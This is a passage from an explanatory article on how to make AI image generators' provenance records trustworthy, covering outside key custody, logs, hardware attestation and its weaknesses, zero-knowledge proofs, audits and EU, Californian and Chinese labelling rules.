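| Key custodian | Re-sign its history unnoticed | Get a signature on a false record |

The custodian makes it much harder to rewrite old records. A generator with its own key could re-sign a billion of them overnight on one laptop. If the custodian's contract allowed 20 million signatures a day, twice the normal traffic, only 10 million a day would be left for re-signing. The job would then take at least 100 days, and the custodian would see it happening. Outside custody also protects the key from thieves. *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025), a design for safer cameras, reports that the security firm ElcomSoft extracted signing keys from the firmware of Canon and Nikon cameras.

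The generator also loses its easiest way to disown a picture, which is to claim that someone stole the key, because the custodian can say whether anyone did. But the generator could claim instead that someone stole its password for the custodian's service. The custodian would have a record of the request but couldn't tell who sent it.

An outside custodian still signs whatever the generator sends. If the generator describes the flooded station as a photograph, the custodian receives 32 bytes that look like any other hash. Jang calls the same problem in cameras "garbage in, gospel out". A custodian that received the whole record could refuse any record not labelled "AI-generated", since a company that only runs an image model has no reason to sign camera pictures. It could also publish how many signatures it makes each day, which would expose a generator that signed more pictures than it logged.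 A picture that the generator neither signed nor logged would not appear in either count.

The viewer now has to trust the outside firms, which the generator chooses and pays. Two log operators help only if they are independent of each other, which the certificate issuers WoSign and StartCom were not. Witnesses can prevent different people from being shown different versions of the log, but they can't prevent records from being left out.

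### Hardware that reports which program is running

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on current AI servers. The hardware encrypts the program's memory, detects tampering, and signs a measurement, essentially a hash of the software loaded at launch. The signature can be traced to the manufacturer, so someone elsewhere can check which program started, a process called attestation.

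A generator could combine attestation with an outside key custodian:

1. The server loads the image model and the signing program, and the hardware measures them.
2. The custodian checks the signed measurement against a list of approved programs.
3. If it matches, the custodian sends the signing key in encrypted form, so that only the protected program can read it.
4. The program makes a picture, signs its record and waits for a receipt from the log before releasing the file.

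This could prevent false labels as well as altered ones. If reviewers have read the program and confirmed that it signs only pictures its own model has just made, and always labels them AI-generated, the company's staff cannot get it to sign the flooded station as a photograph. The viewer still has to trust the reviewers and the chip makers. A measurement taken at launch also doesn't show whether somebody later exploited a bug in the program, like the one that let pictures from elsewhere into Nikon's camera.

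Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a large system of this kind, which Apple introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The system protects privacy and does not label pictures. Apple promises to use each request only to answer it and then delete it, and the design lets outsiders check the software behind that promise.

Apple records the measurement of every software release in a public append-only log. It publishes the software itself within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if the related updates are out, so that researchers can inspect it. Before an iPhone sends a request, it checks the servers' attestations against the log and encrypts the request only for servers running listed software. Apple would therefore have to list a different program before iPhones would use a server running it, and researchers could then examine that program.

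The users' devices therefore enforce the rule, much as browsers enforce certificate logging. But Apple also writes the software that does the checking, and it built the first servers with its own chips. An outside observer monitors part of Apple's tampering checks on new servers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an extension to Google's data centres, with processors from Intel and NVIDIA. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of the machines there. For components that could leak users' data, the attestation has to rest on at least two independent vendors, so one dishonest or compromised vendor could not defeat it alone. Apple still decides which software its devices will accept.

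An image generator could copy much of this design, but its customers would have less reason to enforce it. People sending private medical questions want their phones to reject an unlisted server, while a customer ordering a fake news picture may prefer a server that keeps no records.

The company could also run a second copy of its model on an ordinary computer. An attestation shows only what one machine is running, so it would not reveal the second copy. That copy could make the picture of the flooded station without a signature or a log entry, and the file would look to a viewer like any other unlabelled picture. To rule this out, the company would have to keep the model inside protected hardware from training onwards and give up ordinary access to it.

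### Attacks by whoever owns the machine

Researchers have also broken the hardware's security. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attached a device to a server's memory and recovered the secret keys that its processor uses for attestation, even though the server had the manufacturer's fully trusted status. With those keys, they could run AI work on an unprotected graphics processor and still pass NVIDIA's attestation check. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

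The attack requires physical access. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to stop attackers with such access. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting to the properties of generative models, also excludes physical attacks. This exclusion is reasonable for a bank that rents servers in a guarded data centre and worries about hackers, but it is a serious problem when the generator itself is the suspect and the server is in its own building.

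The generator should therefore use machines in someone else's data centre, whose owner the viewer also has to trust. Chuang and colleagues report that some services have begun checking where a processor is, or accepting only particular processors known to be in secure places. They expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future, because Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. Attestation can also fail without anyone opening a server. At an IETF event in Vienna in July, Sardar (2026) presented a flaw in attestation protocols.

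### Proving that a model made a picture

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. To use one, the generator first publishes a commitment to its model, which is like a hash of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. For each picture, it then proves that

y = F(W, x, r)

where y is the picture, W the weights, x the prompt, r the random starting numbers and F the published procedure for running the model. The verifier needs the picture, the commitment and the proof, but not the weights. Depending on the design, the prompt can stay secret too.

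Most recent progress has been on text models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that could reveal, for example, that a service had secretly substituted a cheaper model. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes a similar system and explains one difficulty. Models normally calculate with rounded fractions, and the results can change slightly with the software or with how many requests the server handles together. A proof needs exact results, so the provider has to convert the model to whole-number arithmetic and serve that version to customers. Solberg's converted model chose the same next word, or piece of a word, as the original 86.3% of the time.

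For a large image model, Chen, Tang and Kang (2025), in *ZKTorch*, proved a run of Stable Diffusion XL.

| System | What it proved | Time to prove | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKTorch, 2025 | Stable Diffusion XL, on a very small input | 19 hours on a 64-thread server | 146 MB |
| Sable, 2026 | 4,096 tokens (pieces of words) through a text model with 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor | 141 MB |
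| FlashProve, 2026 | 1,024 tokens through a text model with 400 billion weights | About 9 seconds each, in batches of 24 | About 19 MB |

The image in the ZKTorch test would have been only 32 by 32 pixels, and a normal picture from this model has about a thousand times as many. The published time also appears to cover one pass through the model's main network, which usually runs at least twenty times per picture. Proving twenty passes would take more than ten days even at the tiny size. A generator that makes ten million pictures a day would need about eight million such servers to prove one pass per 32-by-32 picture. Checking each proof took another 17 minutes.

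These figures are probably out of date. In the same tests, ZKTorch took 44 minutes to prove one token from a text model with seven billion weights. Sable averages about 0.02 seconds per token on a model more than four times as large, although it uses a graphics processor and spreads some of the work over thousands of tokens. Nobody seems to have published a comparable result for a large image model. *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (2026) describes image models with 35 million to 120 million weights as well within the range of current systems, but Stable Diffusion XL has 3.5 billion.

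Proofs for text still take far longer than the work they check. Sable's take 41 to 50 times as long, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. If proving an image took 50 times as long as making it, a picture made in four seconds would take more than three minutes to prove, and the generator would need roughly 50 times as much hardware to prove every picture as it uses to make them.

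A company could instead save the prompt and starting numbers and produce a proof only when somebody disputes a picture. Even a 19-hour proof might be worthwhile for a picture that had caused a panic. But a company that didn't want to produce the proof could claim to have lost the starting numbers.

Methods that need less computation than a full proof also prove less. *ZK-WAGON* (2025) covers only selected layers of an image model. *PP-Mark* (2026) proves that a picture's watermark matches a secret key, without re-running the model that made the picture. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the provider commit to all the intermediate results of a run, then reveal a few for checking. A provider that cheats might pass one such check but would risk being caught over many. On a text model with seven billion weights, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds,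 compared with 388 seconds for a full proof from an older system.

The proof also has to hide the weights if the company wants to keep its model secret. FlashProve hides them, but Sable's proofs do not. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of Sable's proofs would reveal a closed model. A generator making ten million pictures a day would issue that many in three minutes.

With a full proof, the viewer no longer has to trust the generator or a chip maker about the calculation. They still have to trust the checking software, and whoever confirms that the published commitment belongs to the model the company describes. They also need to know what the input was, because many image models can take a picture and change it only slightly. A company could feed in a photograph of a police beating, ask for almost no change, and truthfully prove that its model had produced the result. To rule this out,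 the proof would need to show that there was no input picture.

A proof also covers only the output that somebody submits with it. According to Solberg, if a provider cuts a reply short, FlashProve accepts it as a shorter reply. A generator can also make a picture without ever producing a proof. A viewer learns as little from a missing proof as from a missing label.

### Auditing with test requests

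An auditor can look for missing records by ordering pictures like any other customer. The auditor saves each file, allows time for the generator to log it, and asks for an inclusion proof. If the generator leaves out a fraction p of its pictures at random, the chance that n requests reveal at least one omission is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a generator that omits 1%, 300 requests give

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

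or about a 95% chance of catching it. The number of requests needed for that chance rises as omissions become rarer:

| Share of pictures omitted | Omitted per day, out of ten million | Requests for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 29 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 10 | About 3 million |

The generator should have to sign every reply, and the signed reply should include the picture's hash. Otherwise the generator could claim that the auditor had made the unlogged file with another model. The viewer has to trust that the auditor is independent and reports all the results.

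The calculation assumes that a test request is as likely to go unlogged as any other. A generator may be able to recognise auditors by their accounts, payment cards, internet addresses or unusual prompts, and log everything they order. If it recognises 90% of the tests, only 30 of the 300 requests can reveal an omission, and the chance of finding one falls to 26%. If it recognises them all, the chance is zero and the audit report will show no omissions. Auditors can make themselves harder to recognise by working through ordinary customers' accounts and copying their habits.

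Test requests can't do much to catch a company that omits records only for chosen customers. If it offers a political consultancy pictures without records but logs everyone else's, even a million requests from other accounts would find nothing. Omissions that depend on the subject are easier to catch. If the company leaves out every picture of one candidate, 300 random requests may miss this, but one request for a picture of that candidate will reveal it.

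Yao and Juarez (2026), in *FARE*, study a related kind of cheating, in which a company passes certification with one image model and later switches to a cheaper one. They train a detector on 100,000 pictures from the certified model to judge whether a new picture could have come from it. They set the detector to reject about 1% of genuine pictures, so an audit of 300 pictures would produce around three false alarms even if the company had not switched models.

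The detector needs only a picture, but it would probably reject many genuine ones copied from social media, because Yao and Juarez train it to treat compression, blurring and cropping as signs of a change. Auditors therefore probably can't rely on it to check pictures that customers have already posted online, which would be useful because the company could not have recognised them as tests. Yao and Juarez also point out that a watermark cannot replace the detector, since a company that holds the watermarking key can put the certified model's mark on pictures from another model.

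### When the customer wants no record

Customers could do much of the auditors' checking. Suppose the app they use checks one picture in a thousand for a valid receipt and reports any failure. A generator making ten million pictures a day would face 10,000 checks, and its operator would not know which pictures the app would choose. If the generator left a random 1% of pictures out of its records, the app would report about 100 failures on the first day.

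This check works only if the customer wants the record to exist. A customer who plans to pass off the picture of the flooded station as news does not want a receipt and will not complain if there isn't one. They can request the picture through a channel without the checking app, and a company that also wants no record can send it without logging it.

Outside time-stamps, witnesses and receipts do not prevent this, because neither side submits anything to them. In other systems, someone with an interest in checking can do so. A bank searches certificate logs because a false certificate could harm it, and an iPhone's owner benefits when the phone rejects an unlisted server. The people deceived by the fake flooded station were not there when the company generated it, and may not know there was a transaction to check.

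### Leaks, watermarks, witnesses and inspections

Even if a company and a customer keep their arrangement private, the customer may leak the original file, or a hacker may publish the company's storage. To show from this evidence that the log is incomplete, an investigator has to connect an unlogged file to the company.

A watermark can link a picture to the company if the company left it on. Software that skips the log may still use a model with a built-in watermark. Investigators could also collect pictures from the internet that carry the company's watermark and look for each one in the log. If they found 300 in a random sample and all had entries, they could be about 95% confident that the company omitted less than 1% of such pictures. The company could not have prepared for this test by recognising the auditors. But the sample would leave out pictures without a watermark, which a dishonest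 company would be most likely to leave unlogged. Finding the entries for altered copies would also require a fingerprint search.

The picture may also contain traces of the model. *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes adding noise to a generated picture and comparing how different models would remove it. The differences can help identify which model made the picture, including models adapted with a small amount of extra training. This evidence is statistical and doesn't identify who ran the model, so it is more useful against a company that has never released its model than against one whose model anybody can download.

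An employee may know that the company runs a second copy of its model, or that a setting turns off logging for certain accounts. The company could dismiss copied documents as forgeries, so the employee could obtain an outside time-stamp for a list of the unlogged pictures' hashes before the pictures become public. If the picture of the flooded station later appeared online and its hash was on the list, the employee could prove that whoever wrote the list already had access to that exact file. Investigators would still need other evidence that the file came from the company.

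Inspectors with access to the company's buildings could compare the log with invoices, network traffic and computing time. If each picture takes two seconds on a graphics processor, ten million pictures a day would keep about 230 processors busy around the clock, and an extra 1% would need only two or three more. Ordinary testing and failed requests could easily hide a difference that small, but not a second service as large as the first. Inspectors could also look for copies of the model on machines without attestation, but only in the buildings they know about.

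## What the European Union requires of generators

Inspectors can compare a generator's log with its invoices only if the law gives them access, and a company has little reason to record an embarrassing picture unless it could be penalised for leaving it out. The EU's AI Act provides for inspections and fines, but it requires generators to mark their output, not to keep a log. Under Article 50(2), companies that provide AI systems must ensure that synthetic images, audio, video and text carry a machine-readable mark that others can detect. The method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible and allowing for its cost.

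Article 50(4) adds a duty for those who use the systems. A political consultancy that makes a deepfake, for example, must disclose that the content is artificial. But the Act's definition of a user, which IPTC quotes, excludes personal, non-professional activity, so the duty doesn't cover someone who posts the flooded station from a private account for fun.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act, gave systems on the market before that date until 2 December to start marking. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the original deadline. The picture of the flooded station dates from 5 May, so Article 50 did not oblige the generator to mark it. Article 50 would oblige the generator to mark the same picture if a customer in the EU ordered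 it today.

### Marking a picture under the Code of Practice

Article 50 does not specify how to mark a picture, but the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out one way to comply. The European Commission published the code on 10 June, and the law firm Reed Smith reports that the Commission and a board of member states found it adequate in July. Companies that sign can rely on its measures to demonstrate compliance, although signing is not conclusive evidence. The Commission warns that companies using other methods will have to justify them to different national authorities, which will assess them individually.

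For a picture, the Code normally requires two kinds of mark, one of which is signed and time-stamped metadata recording whether AI generated or manipulated the content. IPTC believes only C2PA's technology meets this description, though the Code does not name it. A signatory could not use the misleading manifest from the test with 500 generated images, because that manifest left out the AI origin.

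The second mark is an imperceptible watermark. The Code lists compression, cropping, screenshots, printing and scanning among the changes that the marks should survive together, but it sets no minimum success rate and doesn't require the watermark to lead to a particular record. In March, *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) had proposed an identifier in the metadata and a second, publicly readable watermark that repeated it. A newsroom with a screenshot could have used the identifier to look for the original metadata. The final version dropped this requirement, so a watermark that shows only which system made the picture is enough.

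Signatories must also provide a free way to detect their marks. Those whose systems have fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use, but may never charge regulators, journalists, fact-checkers or researchers. If a company closes, it must give its detector to the authorities so that they can still recognise its old pictures. The Code does not require the company to hand over its records.

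A newsroom that doesn't know which model made a picture may have to try one detector after another. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make this easier in one of several ways:

- a standard connection that sends each query to the right detector
- a public signpost in the picture that names the detector to use
- a shared detector that any signatory can join
- another method that works comparably well

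Platforms could still strip the metadata before anyone checks it. Signatories that run platforms are only encouraged to preserve it.

### How logging became optional

*First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, December 2025) proposed that signatories keep fingerprints or logs "where necessary" to make up for weaknesses in the other marks. Even this would not have created a ledger, because the draft called for a way to check whether a system had made a given output, but not for an append-only log, receipts or copies held by outsiders.

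The second draft made logging optional. Bontcheva and colleagues explained in their introduction that they had made measures going beyond the AI Act voluntary, but they did not list those measures. The clause on logging mentions privacy, security, cost and the difficulty of operating at scale.

These concerns make sense for logging as the Code defines it, which is recording content word for word so that people can search it. They apply less to a log of hashes. Ten million records a day at 576 bytes each, the size used earlier, would take up 5.8 gigabytes, or about two terabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Hashes also reveal much less than the pictures themselves, provided that the records don't identify the customer.

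Under the final Code, a company that keeps an optional log must let customers control what it logs and for how long, and must delete logged content once it has served its purpose. These conditions would make the log hard to use as a complete record. Someone planning to pass off the flooded station as news could ask the company not to log it. The deletion rule is less of a problem for an append-only log, since the company can delete the picture and keep the hash. It is unclear whether the conditions apply to a log of hashes, which fits neither the Code's definition of logging nor its definition of fingerprinting. The Code defines fingerprints as descriptions that still work after somebody alters the content, and an exact hash no longer matches once the content changes.

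The Code also limits optional logs to output and states that it creates no general commitment to keep prompts. Kamimura's proposed log, which records a hash of every prompt before the safety check, would go beyond that limit. But such records could matter under another part of the Omnibus, which bans certain AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. One test is whether the provider has reasonable safeguards and corrects misuse that it observes or learns about. Although the Code does not call for a log of refusals, keeping one could help a company defend itself.

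### No outside clock, log, key custodian or audit

The Code requires none of the four outside checks that would limit a generator's control over its own records.

| Outside check | What the Code requires instead | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time-stamp from another organisation | A time-stamp on the signed metadata, if the system has access to the time | Whose clock supplies the time |
| Independent log | Nothing | Whether any log exists, and who could check it |
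| Separate custody of the signing key | Secure use of certificates and confidential private keys | Who holds the key, and who can see how often it signs |
| Audit of completeness | Tests of how well the marks and detectors work | Whether any output left the system unmarked |

A generator can therefore meet these requirements with its own clock and key, and without keeping a log. It may hire outsiders for any of these jobs, but the Code gives it no particular reason to. The metadata must include a time-stamp, but the Code only encourages stating when the system generated the picture, so a company could pass off an old picture as new.

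The rules on testing became looser between drafts. Under the March draft, a company that wanted to use a different marking method would have had to prove its quality on independently verified benchmarks. Under the final text, companies should use recognised benchmarks and, until those exist, may use documented internal tests that authorities can review. Companies may bring in independent experts but don't have to. These tests measure whether a detector finds marks in a sample of the company's pictures, so they would not reveal a second copy of the model that adds no marks.

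WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, commented on the second draft of the Code and asked for stronger public reporting requirements. Under the final Code, a company must document how it complies, but only the authorities can ask to see the documents.

The Code does give outsiders some useful evidence, because anyone who checks a picture can request a signed copy of the result, with the picture's hash and the time. Suppose a newsroom checks the picture of the flooded station on the day it appears, and the generator's detector recognises it. If the company later changes its detector and denies making the picture, the newsroom can produce the company's own signed result. An outside time-stamp on that result would also stop the company from disputing when it was issued. This works only for pictures that somebody checks, and if a picture left the system unmarked,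 the signed result would show that the detector found nothing.

### Who has signed

By 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the part on marking. The 103 include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and the image-model maker Black Forest Labs. xAI, Amazon, Apple, Midjourney and Adobe are not listed for that part. The list doesn't record refusals, so a missing company may have declined or may still sign. Adobe already builds Content Credentials into its programs, so its absence is weak evidence that it opposes marking. All these companies must obey Article 50 if they provide systems covered by it in the EU.

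Even a full list of the large companies would leave out models that people run at home. The first draft of the Code required signatories that released downloadable models to build a watermark into them, but acknowledged that the watermark's security would be limited because its key has to be distributed with the model. The final Code only encourages model makers to build in a watermark.

### Inspections and fines

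The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and systems built into the largest online platforms. Grok on X appears to meet both descriptions. National authorities supervise the rest.

The Omnibus gives the AI Office much stronger powers than an auditor who orders test pictures has. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its data, question its staff and appoint outside auditors. It can also order the company to keep any data needed to assess compliance. A generator under such an order could no longer delete its server records and invoices every week, and inspectors could compare them with its output. But the order cannot recover data the company has already deleted, and the right of entry doesn't extend to a data centre in Texas. There, the AI Office would have to rely on remote inspection and orders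 to provide access.

| Conduct | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Failing to mark output | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Giving the AI Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Continuing to resist an inspection or a binding order | 5% of average daily turnover for each day |

According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the first of these maximums applies to breaches of the marking duty. In the first two rows, large companies face the higher of the two amounts. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million for unmarked output, and up to about €1.4 million for each day it kept inspectors out. The AI Office generally has five years to impose a penalty, counted from the infringement or, if it continues, from the day it stops, so it generally can't fine a company for a breach that stays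 hidden longer than that.

If the picture of the flooded station carries the required marks, the generator has met its duty under Article 50, even if it left the picture out of its voluntary log. A false date in the log probably wouldn't break the article either, since the duty concerns artificial origin. The company would run a risk if the AI Office asked for its records. It may decline a simple request for information, but if it answers, the answer must not be incorrect or misleading. If the AI Office demands the information by formal decision, an incomplete answer can also lead to a fine. These rules are the closest the EU comes to requiring a complete log, and they apply only when information is requested.

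The combination could discourage honest companies from keeping records. A company without a log cannot hand over a false one, and it avoids the risk of having to explain every gap in a detailed one. The AI Office could correct this by ordering companies to retain data, but it would have to issue a separate order to each company.

### What a fine adds to a signature

A signature gives the person holding the key no reason to tell the truth, but a fine can. Suppose a consultancy offers the company with a turnover of €10 billion €1 million for a batch of unmarked pictures. If F is the fine and q is the probability that the authorities discover and punish the omission, a company that cares only about money will refuse when

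q × F > €1 million

With the maximum fine of €300 million, q must exceed one in 300. Damage to the company's reputation would lower that threshold. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and a fine of €10 million would raise the threshold to one in ten.

It is difficult to discover that a company leaves pictures unmarked only for the consultancy. Test requests will not reveal it, so the probability of discovery, q, depends on a leak, an inspection or traces of the model in the pictures. If q is zero, doubling the fine does not deter the company.

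Small companies are also harder to deter. For them, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would face a fine of at most €60,000 for unmarked output. It could accept the consultancy's €1 million and still make a profit even if it were certain to be caught. The authorities could order it to withdraw its system from the market, which would hurt a long-term business but not one set up for a single election.

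Even when a regulator traces an unmarked picture to the company's model, the company can reply that it delivered the picture with both marks and that the customer removed them. If the company had recorded the hash of every file it delivered and anchored the log, the regulator could look up the unmarked file, and a match would show that the company had delivered it in that state. An honest company could use the same log to show in its defence that it had delivered a marked version with a different hash. A dishonest company would not have logged the delivery, but it would then have nothing to support its claim.

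WoSign's case shows how evidence and punishment work together. The company might have gone on blaming its software if there had been no outside logs. Even with those logs, it could have admitted everything and carried on if browser makers had been unable to shut it out of the market.

### Record-keeping in California and China

California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, applies to generators with more than a million monthly users. China has had rules on deepfakes and other synthetic content since January 2023 and added its *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* in September 2025.

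| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required contents of the hidden mark | Under the Code, whether AI generated or manipulated the content | Provider, system and version, time, unique identifier | AI origin, provider's name or code, content number |
| Must the generator keep a log? | No | No | Yes |
| Who can inspect its records? | The AI Office or national authorities | The Act creates no right of inspection | Internet, telecommunications and police authorities |

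California's Act requires the time and the unique identifier that the EU's Code leaves optional or omits. An identifier would make a record easier to find, but the Act doesn't require the generator to keep a record. It does require a free public detection tool. The state's attorney general and local government lawyers can sue for $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A violation that continued for a year would cost about $1.8 million, which a large company could easily afford.

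Under the Chinese measures, a generator may supply a picture without a visible label if a customer asks for one, but only after an agreement makes the customer responsible for labelling it. The generator must then keep a log that includes who received the picture for at least six months, even though this is when a customer has most reason to avoid a log. A customer who ordered an unlabelled picture of a flooded station on 5 May would be on record until at least early November.

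The generator still keeps this log itself, and the measures require neither a hash chain nor an outside copy, so the generator could alter an entry before an inspection. The log also identifies the customer, which the hash logs described earlier do not need to do. Chinese police could use it to find whoever ordered a fake disaster picture or a cartoon of an official. The measures give a newspaper checking whether a pictured flood was real no right to see the log.
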